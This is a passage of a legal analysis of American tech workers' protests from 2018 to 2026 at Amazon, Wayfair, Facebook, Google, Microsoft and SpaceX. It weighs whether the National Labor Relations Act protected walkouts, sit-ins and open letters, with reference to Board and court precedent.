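*The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) places these events in a longer history of organising in the American technology industry. It traces that history back to the 1960s and 1970s, when Computer People for Peace protested against the Vietnam War at computing conferences and Black employees organised at IBM and Polaroid. It describes a new wave of organising during the first Trump administration, driven by the #MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements and by anger at the industry's part in surveillance, climate change and war.

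Emily Mazo, a researcher at Columbia University, thinks tech workers' focus changed around 2019, according to Bansal (2026), *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*. From roughly 2014 to 2019, they mostly organised around outside issues such as immigration and government contracts, and also around race and gender discrimination. From 2019 to 2022, they turned to pay transparency, reinstatement of dismissed colleagues, and unions. Mazo thinks this happened because employers had ignored or punished the earlier protests, and staff learned from this that their interests differed from their bosses'.

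The Google case fits this account fairly well. Duke, Spiers and Waldman took part in early attempts to unionise there, and in January 2021 employees launched the Alphabet Workers Union. People can join this minority union without a workplace vote, but it has no legal right to bargain for the staff. The timing fits less well, because the HCL workers in Pittsburgh voted for their union two months before the November dismissals. Sum and colleagues also cite research finding that people who take part in social and ethical activism are much more likely to join labour organising. Protest may lead people to unions, as Mazo believes, or the same sort of person may be drawn to both.

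Mazo's categories also differ from the law's. She counts gender discrimination as an outside issue, but the Board treats harassment as a working condition, so the 2018 walkout was the best protected of Google's early protests. Contracts with armies and border agencies are outside issues, and the Act may not protect protests over them. Staff kept protesting about these contracts after they turned to unions, as Google's 2024 sit-ins showed.

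Bansal sees a third wave now, shaped by layoffs since late 2022 and by companies' claims that AI can do programmers' work. She interviewed Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and union member, who said conversations about organising had doubled in a year but staff could no longer count on finding other jobs. In 2018, when Google's engineers could easily have left for a competitor, the company gave up a Pentagon contract although no law required it to. Engineers who fear losing their jobs have less bargaining power and will need legal protection more often.

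## Amazon, Wayfair and Facebook: walkouts of 2019 and 2020

In September 2019, Amazon's office staff walked out over the company's carbon emissions. Amazon later fired two of the organisers, and it settled with them in 2021 after the Board's Seattle office took up their case. The case rested on the two women's support for Amazon's warehouse workers during the Covid-19 pandemic, so it did not test whether the NLRA protects climate protests.

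### The Amazon climate walkout

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, an internal group, began in late 2018 by filing a shareholder resolution, which its members could do because they were paid partly in stock. The resolution would have made Amazon report on its plans for climate change. According to WIRED, Amazon announced a target for cutting carbon emissions from its deliveries as the resolution gained support, and the next day a senior company lawyer asked the employees whether they would withdraw it. They refused, and more than 8,000 colleagues signed a public letter backing them. Shareholders rejected the resolution in May 2019.

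The group then called a walkout for 20 September, to coincide with a worldwide climate strike. It demanded zero emissions by 2030, an end to custom contracts that help oil and gas companies extract fuel faster, and an end to donations to politicians and lobbyists who deny climate change.

CNN (2019) reported that more than 900 employees had pledged to join by 9 September, and more than 1,800, in 14 countries, by the day of the walkout. The organisers estimated that over 3,000 technology workers walked out in Seattle. That figure probably includes staff from Google and other companies who joined the rally, and the Associated Press (2019) put the number of Amazon participants only in the "hundreds". Amazon had about 50,000 workers in the city, so even the organisers' estimate would represent a small minority of them.

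The day before the walkout, Amazon (2019) announced the Climate Pledge, a commitment to reach net zero carbon by 2040, and an order for 100,000 electric delivery vans. The organisers called it a "huge win" but not enough. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, promised to review political donations but refused to drop oil and gas customers. According to GeekWire, Amazon's position is that its climate programmes were under way before the group existed. Amazon is very unlikely to have arranged the van order in the few weeks after employees announced the walkout, but the protest may well have influenced the date of the announcement and perhaps its ambition.

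Many participants used paid vacation, which protected them in practice but did not bring their cause within Section 7. Amazon could have granted all three demands, so the legal difficulty was their subject matter. Under the direct-nexus test, the employees would have had to connect emissions to someone's working conditions, and they made little attempt to do so. They did ask Amazon to try out electric vehicles first in the communities most affected by its pollution. The link would have been much easier to argue if they had asked for the vehicles because drivers were breathing diesel fumes.

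### Warnings under the press rule

Employees say Amazon changed its policy on talking to the press one day after they announced the walkout. Under the updated rule, staff needed approval before speaking about Amazon in any public forum where they were identified as employees. Amazon replied that it had started the revision that spring and wanted to make approvals easier, which is compatible with the employees' account of the timing.

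After the walkout, Amazon began to enforce its rule against unauthorised public comments. Insurance Journal's *Employee Climate Group Claims Amazon Threatened Firings for Speaking Out* (2020) reports that, according to Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, managers told four employees they had broken the rule and threatened to fire two of them. One of the two was Maren Costa, a user-experience designer who had spoken to the *Washington Post*. The human resources department warned her by email that further unauthorised comments could lead to "formal corrective action, to and including termination", according to The Guardian's *Amazon threatened to fire workers speaking out on climate, employees say* (2020). On 26 January 2020, 357 employees deliberately broke the rule together by publicly criticising the company, according to the group's press release *Hundreds of Amazon Workers Defy Company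 Policy* (2020).

A rule like Amazon's can violate the Act even if the first employee it is applied to was talking about something the Act does not protect. In *LA Specialty Produce* (October 2019) the Board said that a company may decide who speaks to the press on its behalf, but may not generally bar employees from speaking for themselves. Amazon's rule, as staff described it, would have required a warehouse worker to ask permission before telling a reporter about injuries. In *Continental Group* (2011) the Board had also held that discipline under an overbroad rule can be unlawful where the employee's conduct, though not itself protected, touches on the concerns behind Section 7. Costa could have argued that her climate remarks fell within that decision because she spoke for a group of colleagues about their own employer. That would have been a better argument than claiming that carbon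 emissions were a working condition.

### Why Amazon fired Cunningham and Costa

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread through Amazon's warehouses, the climate group began supporting the people who worked there. Emily Cunningham, another user-experience designer and leader of the group, wrote on Twitter on 27 March that a "lack of safe and sanitary working conditions" endangered them and the public. Grist reports that she and Costa each offered to match up to $500 in donations to warehouse workers. They then invited colleagues to an online event where technology staff could hear from warehouse employees. Amazon fired both women in April, shortly after the invitation, which Costa later said had provoked the company.

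Amazon said it had dismissed them for repeatedly breaking internal policies, and that the right to criticise working conditions did not bring "blanket immunity" from its rules. Some employees called in sick in protest, and Tim Bray, a vice president in the cloud business, resigned.

The United Food and Commercial Workers' local union in Seattle filed a charge for the two women on 1 October 2020, just inside the six-month limit. They were not members of the union, but anyone may file a charge with the Board. Fox Business' *Amazon illegally fired outspoken employees* quotes the union's allegation that Amazon had fired them over their "support for fellow Amazon employees' working conditions". The union also accused Amazon of enforcing its communication and non-solicitation policies selectively, and of having rules so broad that they discouraged staff from using their Section 7 rights. A non-solicitation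 policy restricts employees from asking each other for money or support at work. An employer may have one, but may not enforce it only against people who organise. UFCW 21's *Fired Amazon Workers Reach Settlement with Amazon* (2021), the union's own statement, also describes the women's activities as "in support of Amazon's warehouse workers".

The charge did not depend on the climate campaign, although news reports often mentioned the two together. It was a much easier case than one about climate would have been, because infection control in a warehouse is plainly a working condition. Under *Eastex*, it did not matter that Cunningham and Costa worked at desks.

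### The finding of merit and the settlement

In April 2021 a lawyer in the Board's Seattle office told the women that their charge had merit. This meant the office would prosecute unless Amazon settled, though headlines that week, such as the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon violated law in firing employee activists, NLRB says* (2021), made it sound like a verdict. The office issued a complaint on 14 May and amended it on 9 September, according to the docket for NLRB's *Amazon.com Services LLC*.

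The parties settled on 29 September 2021. Cunningham and Costa said that Amazon would pay their lost wages and post a notice telling technology and warehouse staff nationwide that it could not fire people for organising. Amazon did not admit liability, as CNN's *Amazon settles case with former employees who claim they were illegally fired* (2021) reports, and neither woman returned to work there. The agreement was private, and the union said Amazon had to send it proof that the notices had been posted. In an ordinary Board settlement, the Board checks compliance itself.

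No judge heard evidence, so the case set no precedent even on support for warehouse workers, and it did not test whether a climate protest alone is protected. A hearing might have come closer to the climate question than the charge did, because Amazon's defence was repeated violations and the known warning to Costa concerned her remarks about the climate. To show that it would have fired her anyway, Amazon would probably have had to rely on that warning, and the judge would then have had to decide whether the warning was lawful.

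### Wayfair: furniture for a detention centre

The Wayfair walkout came three months before Amazon's. Business of Home reports that on 13 June 2019 the Boston-based online furniture retailer sold about 1,600 mattresses and 100 bunk beds to BCFS, a non-profit contractor that ran shelters for migrant children. The order, worth over $200,000, was for a centre in Carrizo Springs, Texas. Employees asked the company to stop doing business with BCFS, and 547 signed a letter. Audacy's *Hundreds of Wayfair Workers Walk Out Over Company's Sales* (2019) describes a meeting between the chief executive, Niraj Shah, and several hundred staff on 25 June that changed nothing. Employees then called a walkout for the next afternoon and asked Wayfair to give its $86,000 profit on the sale to RAICES, a Texas charity that gives immigrants legal help.

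Several hundred people gathered near Wayfair's headquarters, where about 7,000 people worked. The crowd included outsiders, and nobody seems to have counted the employees separately. Wayfair kept the order but told staff that morning that it would donate $100,000, the Associated Press (2019) reports. It chose the American Red Cross as the recipient. Managers had indicated that they would not punish participants, according to a Boston Globe report cited by Common Dreams (2019), and no dismissals over the walkout are known.

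Like the three Google engineers who petitioned against border contracts, the staff had a weak legal claim because they objected to a customer. Their single stoppage was easier to defend legally than their reason for it. If a union had called the walkout, it would have risked breaking the rules against secondary boycotts.

### Facebook: the president's post

On 29 May 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, President Trump wrote on Twitter and Facebook that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter put the message behind a warning that it glorified violence, while Facebook left it up. On Monday 1 June hundreds of Facebook employees, most of them at home because of the pandemic, stopped work for the day, and some set automatic email replies saying they were protesting. Most wanted the company to remove or label the post, but the protest had no agreed list of demands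 like the one at Google in 2018.

Facebook told participants they did not have to use vacation days. At a staff meeting on 2 June, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg defended the decision to leave the post in place, but on 5 June he promised to review the rules on threats of state force. At least two engineers resigned publicly.

Facebook dismissed one participant, Brandon Dail, an engineer in Seattle. By his account, which the company confirmed, he was fired for a tweet he sent the day after the walkout, rebuking a colleague who had declined to add a statement supporting Black Lives Matter to a software project's documentation. The dismissal was therefore not a punishment for walking out. Dail would have had difficulty using the Act anyway, because neither Trump's post nor the documentation was obviously connected with working conditions at Facebook. Black employees had complaints about their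 own treatment, and one filed a federal discrimination complaint that July. A walkout over those complaints would have had a strong claim to protection.

Some state and city laws cover political activity more directly than the NLRA does. Seattle forbids employers to discriminate over political ideology, including related conduct that does not interfere with job performance. California's Labor Code bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities. An employee fired over a climate march or a post about a president could plausibly bring a claim under either law. These laws fit a rally on a day's leave better than a stoppage during working hours, and it is uncertain how far they cover a protest against the employer's own business.

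### From climate to layoffs and AI

Amazon staff walked out again at lunchtime on 31 May 2023, over climate, recent layoffs and an order to return to the office three days a week. More than 1,800 had pledged to join worldwide, about 870 of them in Seattle, according to the group's figures in Fortune (2023). The number of pledges was close to that of 2019, but the workers' legal position was much stronger because job cuts and the place of work are ordinary labour issues.

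Amazon Employees for Climate Justice took the same approach in an open letter on AI in November 2025, a month after Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts. The group's website lists 1,235 employee signatories. They complain that managers expect more output on shorter timelines and press them to build AI tools for wasteful purposes, and that warehouse colleagues face faster work and closer surveillance. Some of their demands relate much more closely to their own jobs than others.

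| Demand | Subject | Connection with the signatories' jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A say for non-managers in AI-related layoffs and hiring freezes | Workplace | Direct |
| A say for non-managers in whether and how their own units use AI | Workplace | Direct where AI changes tasks, pace or targets |
| New local renewable power for every data centre, and a detailed plan for meeting climate commitments | Climate | None stated |
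| No custom AI to help oil and gas companies drill | Climate and customers | None stated |
| No AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation | Customers | None stated |

The Act would very probably protect the employees if they walked out over the first two demands. If they walked out only over data-centre power, they would be in the same legal position as the climate marchers of 2019. The working groups they propose would also deal with AI's environmental impact, which makes one climate issue part of a workplace demand. That may be the letter's most useful feature for anyone planning a protest, although the Board could still treat the environmental part as an add-on to the workplace demand.

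Amazon would face a legal problem if it simply agreed to the working groups. Section 8(a)(2) of the Act forbids an employer to dominate or support a labour organisation, a rule Congress wrote to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled. In *Electromation* (1992) the Board applied it to committees that an Indiana manufacturer had created to discuss absenteeism, pay and similar matters with its staff. Amazon could break the rule if it set up and paid for a group that made proposals to management about layoffs.

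In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001), the Board recognised an exception for committees that decide matters themselves, and the signatories do want their groups to have "significant ownership" of decisions. But the more the groups decided, the greater the risk that their members would count as managers, like the professors in *Yeshiva*. Employees could avoid both problems by forming an independent union and bargaining over AI.

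The list of signatories gives job titles and departments but not names. Several signatories are managers or directors, and some of them are probably statutory supervisors, whom Amazon could lawfully fire for signing. For everyone else, anonymity makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove. A software engineer who lost her job in the next round of cuts would have to show that Amazon knew she had signed.

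## Google and Microsoft: sit-ins over military contracts

The employees who walked out at Amazon, Wayfair and Facebook soon went back to work, and none is known to have been fired just for walking out. Google and Microsoft staff who opposed their companies' work for Israel in 2024 and 2025 used more confrontational methods. Some occupied executives' offices until police removed them, and both companies fired people within days. The protesters were objecting to a customer, which is a weak basis for protection under the NLRA. Employees who occupy a building can also lose protection even when they only want higher pay.

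### The Google sit-ins of April 2024

Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021, Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. Google says the work does not involve "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence (Free Malaysia Today, *Ex-Google workers lodge complaint over alleged unlawful dismissals*, 2024). The protesters believed Israel was using the technology to kill people in Gaza. They also said a clause in the contract prevents Google from withdrawing under pressure from activists (The Washington Times, 2024).

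On 16 April 2024 No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign group that includes Google and Amazon employees, led protests at Google offices in New York, Sunnyvale and Seattle, with sit-ins in New York and Sunnyvale. The Forward's *9 Google employees arrested and 28 fired after sit-in* reports that protesters in Sunnyvale entered the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, while those in New York gathered in a common area on the tenth floor. According to Alba and Love (2024), the sit-ins lasted nearly ten hours. Police arrested nine people for trespassing while the protesters streamed the scene online.

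Google fired 28 employees the next day. Chris Rackow, its head of global security, told staff in a memo that protesters "took over office spaces, defaced our property, and physically impeded the work" of colleagues, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google fires 28 workers over sit-in protesting its business ties with Israel* (2024). About 20 more people lost their jobs the following week. National Review reports that No Tech for Apartheid put the total at about 50, which Google declined to confirm. Quartz's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint* describes the 50 as fired or placed on leave, so the number fired may be somewhat lower.

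The group said that some of those fired had taken no part in the sit-ins. Google replied that it had verified each person's involvement and found a direct link to the disruption, according to BW Businessworld. No judge has heard evidence on either claim.

On 29 April the workers filed a one-page charge with the NLRB (many news reports wrongly call it a complaint), alleging that Google had interfered with their right to press for better working conditions. They asked for reinstatement, back pay and a commitment from Google not to retaliate against lawful collective protest, HR Dive reports. As of October 2026, the charge appears to have led to no complaint or ruling. If it is still open, its outcome depends on the General Counsel's office, which in 2025 withdrew the guidance most favourable to such protests.

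### Why seizing a building forfeits protection

The rule against occupations comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Fansteel Metallurgical Corp* (1939). Fansteel, which made rare-metal products in North Chicago, had employed a spy inside its workers' union. On 17 February 1937, it refused to bargain with the union, although 155 of its 229 production and maintenance workers had joined. That afternoon about 95 employees took over two key buildings, and the whole plant stopped. That evening the company's lawyer arrived with police and told the men to leave. When they refused, he announced that they were all fired. They held the buildings for nine days, defied a court order and fought off the sheriff once before his deputies removed them.

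The company had clearly broken the Act, and the Board ordered it to take the strikers back. The Supreme Court refused to enforce that part of the order. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the employees had a right to strike but "no license to commit acts of violence or to seize their employer's plant". Strikers are normally best protected when their employer has committed an unfair labour practice, but that did not help the men who had seized the buildings.

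Fourteen employees had stayed outside and brought the men food, bedding and stoves. The company had not fired them with the others, but the Court held that the Board could not order their reinstatement either, because they had knowingly helped the men defy the court order.

Hughes contrasted the seizure with "a mere quitting of work and statement of grievances". Employees who stop work and briefly stay in the building to speak to a manager may therefore still have protection. The Board and the courts have had to decide when employees have stayed too long or taken over too much of the workplace.

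### The *Quietflex* factors

In *Quietflex* (2005), the Board collected ten factors from its earlier cases. Workers at a manufacturing company had stopped work and gathered in its car park for about 12 hours, until a sheriff's deputy told them to leave. The majority held that the workers had lost protection. Andrew Strom, a union lawyer who writes for the OnLabor blog, quotes Wilma Liebman's dissent: "a parking lot assembly is not a sit-down strike."

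Employees won under the same factors in *Fortuna Enterprises, LP v. National Labor Relations Board*, a 2015 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. At 8 a.m. on 11 May 2006, between 70 and 100 employees of the Los Angeles Airport Hilton gathered in the staff cafeteria to ask a senior manager about a colleague's suspension. They suspected the hotel had suspended him because of his union activities. Within an hour, a housekeeping director told them three times to return to work, the last time threatening to suspend them. But she and other managers also kept promising to try to reach the executives. The employees gave up at about 10.30, and the hotel suspended 77 of them for five days.

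The Board found that the Act had protected the stoppage for its whole length, and the court agreed. The stoppage had a protected purpose and was peaceful and fairly short. Nobody stayed past the end of a shift or tried to seize the cafeteria. The case also clarified that strikers interfere with production only if they prevent other people from working, since every strike withholds the strikers' own labour. Bypassing an employer's grievance procedure, such as the hotel's "open door" policy, is a factor against employees but does not decide the case.

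Employees are in a much stronger position if they move when asked. In *Atlantic Scaffolding* (2011), about 100 workers stopped work inside a Texas refinery and asked for higher pay. They moved to the car park when refinery officials asked them to, and an hour later they moved again to a vacant lot. The NLRB found that their employer had unlawfully fired them.

### The New York sit-in, factor by factor

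The New York protest is a closer case than the Sunnyvale one because the protesters used a shared space rather than an executive's office.

| *Quietflex* factor | New York, 16 April 2024 | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reason for stopping work | Mainly the Nimbus contract, with some complaints about labour conditions | Google, mostly |
| 2. Whether it was peaceful | No known violence, though Google alleged damage to property | Employees, probably |
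| 3. Interference with others' work or access | Google alleged it and the organisers denied it | Depends on witnesses |
| 4. Earlier chance to present grievances | Staff had campaigned openly against Nimbus since 2021 | Google, slightly |
| 5. Warning to leave | Google said it had asked repeatedly | Google |
| 6. Duration | Nearly ten hours | Google |
| 7. Union or grievance procedure | Internal channels, but no union with bargaining rights | Google, slightly |
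| 8. Staying beyond the shift | Into the evening, though salaried staff often have no fixed shift | Google, slightly |
| 9. Attempt to seize property | A common area that others may still have been able to use | Disputed |
| 10. Reason for dismissal | Disruption and obstruction, by Google's account | Google, unless this was a pretext |

The reason for the protest matters most, because the Board uses the ten factors to weigh employees' Section 7 rights against the employer's property rights. If opposition to Nimbus is not a protected cause, the employees have no Section 7 right to weigh, and Google wins however short and quiet the sit-in was. The employees' best answer is that they were also protesting about their own working conditions. Borsa Italiana's *Google fires 28 workers after protesting Israeli AI contract*, which relays a CNBC report, mentions labour conditions alongside the contract.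 The organisers had accused Google of letting Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff face harassment, which is a working condition. Google would say that the protest was political and that this complaint was secondary.

Rackow's memo would not be enough to prove obstruction. In the Hilton case, managers testified that the protest had kept other staff from eating lunch, but the judge rejected this as hearsay, and the hotel called no employee who had been unable to use the cafeteria. Google would need testimony from employees whom the protesters had blocked.

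Even without such witnesses, the employees would struggle to justify the last several hours of the sit-in. The Hilton staff stayed because managers had led them to think an executive might come. There is no sign that Google gave the New York protesters similar hope. They stayed about four times as long as the Hilton staff, and almost as long as the *Quietflex* workers, who lost even though they were outdoors. A Google employee who joined the sit-in for an hour and left at the first request would have a much better case than one whom police arrested that night.

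The Sunnyvale protesters would be in a weaker position because they occupied a room that Kurian needed for his work. Their sit-in was much closer to the one in *Fansteel*, even though they did not shut down the building or fight the police.

Strom thinks most of the ten factors are irrelevant and that each gives the losing side another ground for appeal. The Hilton dispute lasted nine years. The mattress maker Serta fired 13 workers in August 2020 over a brief stoppage to ask for a raise, and the Board took three years to rule the firings unlawful. The NLRB's docket for *Serta Simmons Bedding & Subsidiaries* shows that an appeal then continued until March 2024.

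Under Strom's simpler rule, an employer could fire strikers for staying in a working area only if it had first assured them that it respected their right to strike and clearly warned them of the consequences of staying. The rule would quickly expose an employer whose real objection was to the strike. Google could have complied at Sunnyvale with a short statement, though it might have been reluctant to concede that a protest about Nimbus was a lawful strike.

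### Employees who did not sit in

If Google did fire bystanders, some of them may have better claims than the people police arrested. In *Burnup & Sims* (1964), the Supreme Court held that an employer breaks the Act by firing an employee for misconduct during protected activity if she was not guilty of it, even if the employer honestly believed she was. An employee who stood outside with a leaflet about harassment of her colleagues could rely on this rule if Google fired her because it mistook her for an occupier.

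The rule only helps people who were engaged in protected activity. An employee whose leaflet was only about Nimbus would face the usual difficulty of showing that the Act protects her cause. Someone who was only passing through the tenth floor might have no claim under the Act, since employment at will generally allows a company to fire the wrong person by mistake. If an employee had brought the protesters food, Google could compare her with the fourteen helpers in *Fansteel*. She could answer that those men had helped others defy a court order, while no court had ordered anyone out of Google's offices.

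### A two-hour walkout with the same demand

If the New York employees had instead left their desks at noon, stood on the pavement for two hours with signs demanding an end to Nimbus, and gone back to work, the *Quietflex* factors would not have applied, because nobody would have stayed on Google's property. Google could not have accused them of trespass or obstruction, and the Board presumes that a single short stoppage is a legitimate strike. The only serious dispute would have been whether the law protects a protest over that cause.

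They would probably have lost that dispute under existing precedent, as would the Google engineers who petitioned against border contracts. If the clause is as the protesters describe it, Google might also have argued that it had no power to grant the demand. That argument seems weak because Google chose to sign the contract, but Google would not need it if the Board held that the choice of customer was not a working condition. Oddly, the Act protected Hilton staff who filled a cafeteria and ignored three orders to leave, but it would probably not protect engineers who stood quietly outside and returned on time.

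In practice, Google would have been less likely to fire the workers for a short walkout than for a sit-in. It had let about 20,000 people walk out in 2018, and Wayfair tolerated a walkout over a customer in 2019. Firing several hundred engineers for briefly leaving work would also be much harder to explain to the public than firing people whom police had removed from an executive's office.

The employees could also have strengthened their legal position by asking for something that affected their own jobs, such as action on harassment or a right to transfer off military projects without penalty. A later walkout over the dismissals would have been in an even stronger position. The Hilton employees stopped work over a colleague's suspension, and the D.C. Circuit rejected the hotel's objection to that reason. Google staff who walked out to demand the reinstatement of the alleged bystanders would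 likewise have been protesting about discipline and job security.

Bansal reports that staff in Britain at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, voted in May 2026 to unionise in an effort to stop Google from providing AI for military use. In the United States, a recognised union could not force a company to bargain over its choice of customers. It could negotiate a contract that required good cause for dismissal, though employers usually want a promise not to strike in return.

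### Microsoft in 2025

At Microsoft, the group No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud platform, protested at company events. On 4 April 2025, one employee interrupted a speech by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its consumer AI business, at Microsoft's 50th anniversary event. Another interrupted the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and his predecessors on stage. Microsoft fired the first employee and ended the second's notice period early. In May, it fired an engineer who had shouted during Nadella's speech at a software developer conference.

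In early August *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft announced an outside review on 15 August. Buncombe's *Microsoft workers occupy HQ in protest against company's ties to Israeli military* (2025) reports that less than a week later, dozens of current and former employees occupied part of the company's headquarters campus in Redmond, Washington. On 26 August some of the protesters occupied the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. They hung banners, streamed the sit-in online and renamed the building after a Palestinian engineer killed in Gaza, according to LeadDev. Michigan Public's *Protesters occupy Microsoft office as company reviews its work with Israel's military* (2025) reports that police arrested seven people, including current and former employees.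 Smith told journalists that the protesters had shut other people out of the office and hidden phones there as listening devices.

Microsoft fired four employees that week. The National's *Microsoft fires four workers after protests against its ties to Israel* (2025) reports that Anna Hattle and Riki Fameli had joined the sit-in, while Nisreen Jaradat and Julius Shan had been at the encampments. JNS reports that all four broke into Smith's office, but the Microsoft statement it quotes about Jaradat and Shan refers only to "on-site demonstrations" that had raised safety concerns.

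*Fansteel* would count against Hattle and Fameli whatever their cause, particularly if Smith's account is accurate. Jaradat and Shan, however, were outdoors, and the Board generally lets off-duty employees use outdoor non-working areas of their employer's property for protected activity. A lunchtime rally about pay on the same spot would have been protected. The encampment was harder to defend because it had tents, included people who did not work for Microsoft, and concerned a customer rather than pay.

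*Quietflex* has little relevance to the employees who interrupted speeches, because they had not occupied anything. Even if they had been shouting about pay, Microsoft could now defend the dismissals by proving that it would have fired anyone who disrupted the same event for another reason. That defense comes from a 2020 standard that the Board restored in September 2026.

On 25 September 2025 Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of *The Guardian*'s report. Microsoft kept its other contracts with Israel, including its cybersecurity work. No Azure for Apartheid claimed the decision as a partial win for its organising.

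The timing gives little reason to credit the sit-in. Microsoft had opened the review 11 days before anyone entered Smith's office, and Smith thanked *The Guardian* for its reporting, not the protesters. The campaign may have had some influence earlier. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had already done one review after hearing concerns from employees and the public, but had found no evidence that Israel had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. By September journalists had obtained new evidence, partly from leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company. Employees who spoke to reporters may therefore have affected the decision more than those who occupied the office.

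## SpaceX: the 2022 letter and the fight over who enforces the law

The SpaceX engineers fired in 2022 had a better claim under the NLRA than the Google and Microsoft staff who opposed their employers' work for Israel, because their letter was about sexual harassment and how the company enforced its conduct rules, and they had not staged an occupation. The Board's lawyers took up their case, but no judge ever heard it on the merits. SpaceX first got a federal court to halt the case by challenging the Board's constitutionality, and in 2026 the Board's regional office decided that the agency had no authority over the company.

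### The letter and the dismissals

In May 2022 Business Insider reported that SpaceX had paid a flight attendant $250,000 to settle a claim of sexual misconduct against Elon Musk, its founder and chief executive. Musk denied the claim and joked about it on Twitter. In June a group of employees circulated an open letter inside the company. Engadget's *The NLRB just gave up on SpaceX workers who claim they were illegally fired* reports that the letter mentioned the misconduct allegations and called Musk "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment". It asked SpaceX to condemn his posts publicly, to hold all its leaders equally accountable, and to define its rules on unacceptable behaviour and enforce them consistently.

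SpaceX began firing the people behind the letter within days. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told staff that the letter had made colleagues feel pressured and that the company did not need "overreaching activism". The workers said managers called the letter an "extremist act", according to International Employment Lawyer. Eight engineers who had worked at the company's site in Hawthorne, California, filed charges with the NLRB that November.

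On 3 January 2024 a regional director issued a complaint alleging that SpaceX had interrogated, spied on and retaliated against workers, and that managers had told staff the letter was the reason for the dismissals (Fortune (2024)). According to Proskauer, SpaceX answered that it had fired the engineers for breaking company policies. If managers did name the letter as the reason, that defence would have been difficult under the *Wright Line* test.

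The main legal dispute would probably have been about the letter's subject. The demand that SpaceX distance itself from Musk's posts was the weakest part, since protests about senior executives often have little connection with most employees' jobs. The demand for consistent conduct rules was much stronger, because harassment is a working condition and the company could change how it handled complaints. In a later lawsuit, some of the engineers alleged that co-workers had made harassing comments that "mimicked Musk's posts". If they could prove that, even the first demand would have concerned working conditions.

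### The suit against the Board

SpaceX sued the NLRB in a federal court in Texas the day after the complaint. It argued that the Board's structure was unconstitutional because the President could not freely remove Board members or the administrative law judges who hear the Board's cases. Under the NLRA, the President may remove a Board member only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Board may remove a judge only if the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate agency whose members also have job protection, finds good cause.

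This argument was unrelated to what the engineers had written or why SpaceX had fired them, and any employer facing a complaint could have made it. But it delayed the case, because the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, suspended the hearing while the constitutional claim was pending.

SpaceX sued again in April 2024 over a different complaint, which accused it of using unlawful severance agreements. The best-known ruling in the dispute, the Fifth Circuit's *Space Exploration Technologies Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* (2025), arose from that second suit, not from the open letter. The court combined SpaceX's case with similar suits by Energy Transfer, a pipeline company, and Findhelp, which runs an online directory of social services. On 19 August 2025 it upheld preliminary injunctions that stopped the Board from proceeding against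 any of the three.

The court first had to decide whether it could issue an injunction. The Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 restricts federal courts from doing so in cases that grow out of a labour dispute. The judges held that the Act did not apply, because the employers were suing an agency over the separation of powers, not their workers over pay or conditions.

The Fifth Circuit found the constitutional question easier for the Board's administrative law judges than for its members. It had already ruled in *Jarkesy* (2022) that two layers of job protection were unconstitutional for administrative law judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Board's judges have the same two layers. It called the Board members "a closer call" because the Supreme Court had, in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from removal. But it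 thought the Board too different from the FTC for that precedent to apply, because Board members wield substantial executive power and the Act does not require a balance between the political parties.

In March 2025, under President Trump, the NLRB had already told the court that it would stop defending the removal limits. It still argued that the employers had not suffered the kind of irreparable harm that justifies an injunction.

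The judges divided on that point. The majority relied on *Axon* (2023), in which the Supreme Court described being subjected to an unconstitutional proceeding as a "here-and-now injury" that cannot be undone afterwards. Judge Jacques Wiener dissented as to the Board members. He pointed out that *Axon* had decided only which court could hear such claims. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court had said that an officer with too much job protection still holds office lawfully, so a party must show that the protection caused it some harm. He noted that the Second, Sixth and Tenth Circuits also require this.

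Wiener's view seems better on the facts. President Trump had fired a Board member without cause seven months before the ruling, so it is hard to see how the limits on removal affected anything the Board did to SpaceX. But under the majority's rule, an employer only has to show that the Board is about to hear a case against it, not how the limits affected that case.

The NLRB chose not to appeal, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let a union appeal in its place. Bloomberg Law's *Top Court Nixes Union's Bid to Appeal Ruling in NLRB's Place* (2025) describes the appeals court's ruling as having "ripped a hole in labor law enforcement". The ruling may also affect workers outside the three states that court covers. The engineers had worked in California, but SpaceX sued in Texas, and other companies with a base there could try the same thing if staff elsewhere file a charge.

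### How SpaceX became a carrier by air

SpaceX also argued that it was a carrier by air, which would place it under the Railway Labor Act and outside the NLRA. In March 2024 a divided Board refused to dismiss the engineers' case on this ground, though its only Republican member preferred to refer the question elsewhere (Law360's *SpaceX Jurisdiction Claims In Firing Row Nixed By Split NLRB*). After President Trump dismissed the General Counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, in January 2025, SpaceX asked again. That April her acting successor joined the company in asking the Fifth Circuit to allow a referral to the National Mediation Board, the federal agency that administers the Railway Labor Act.

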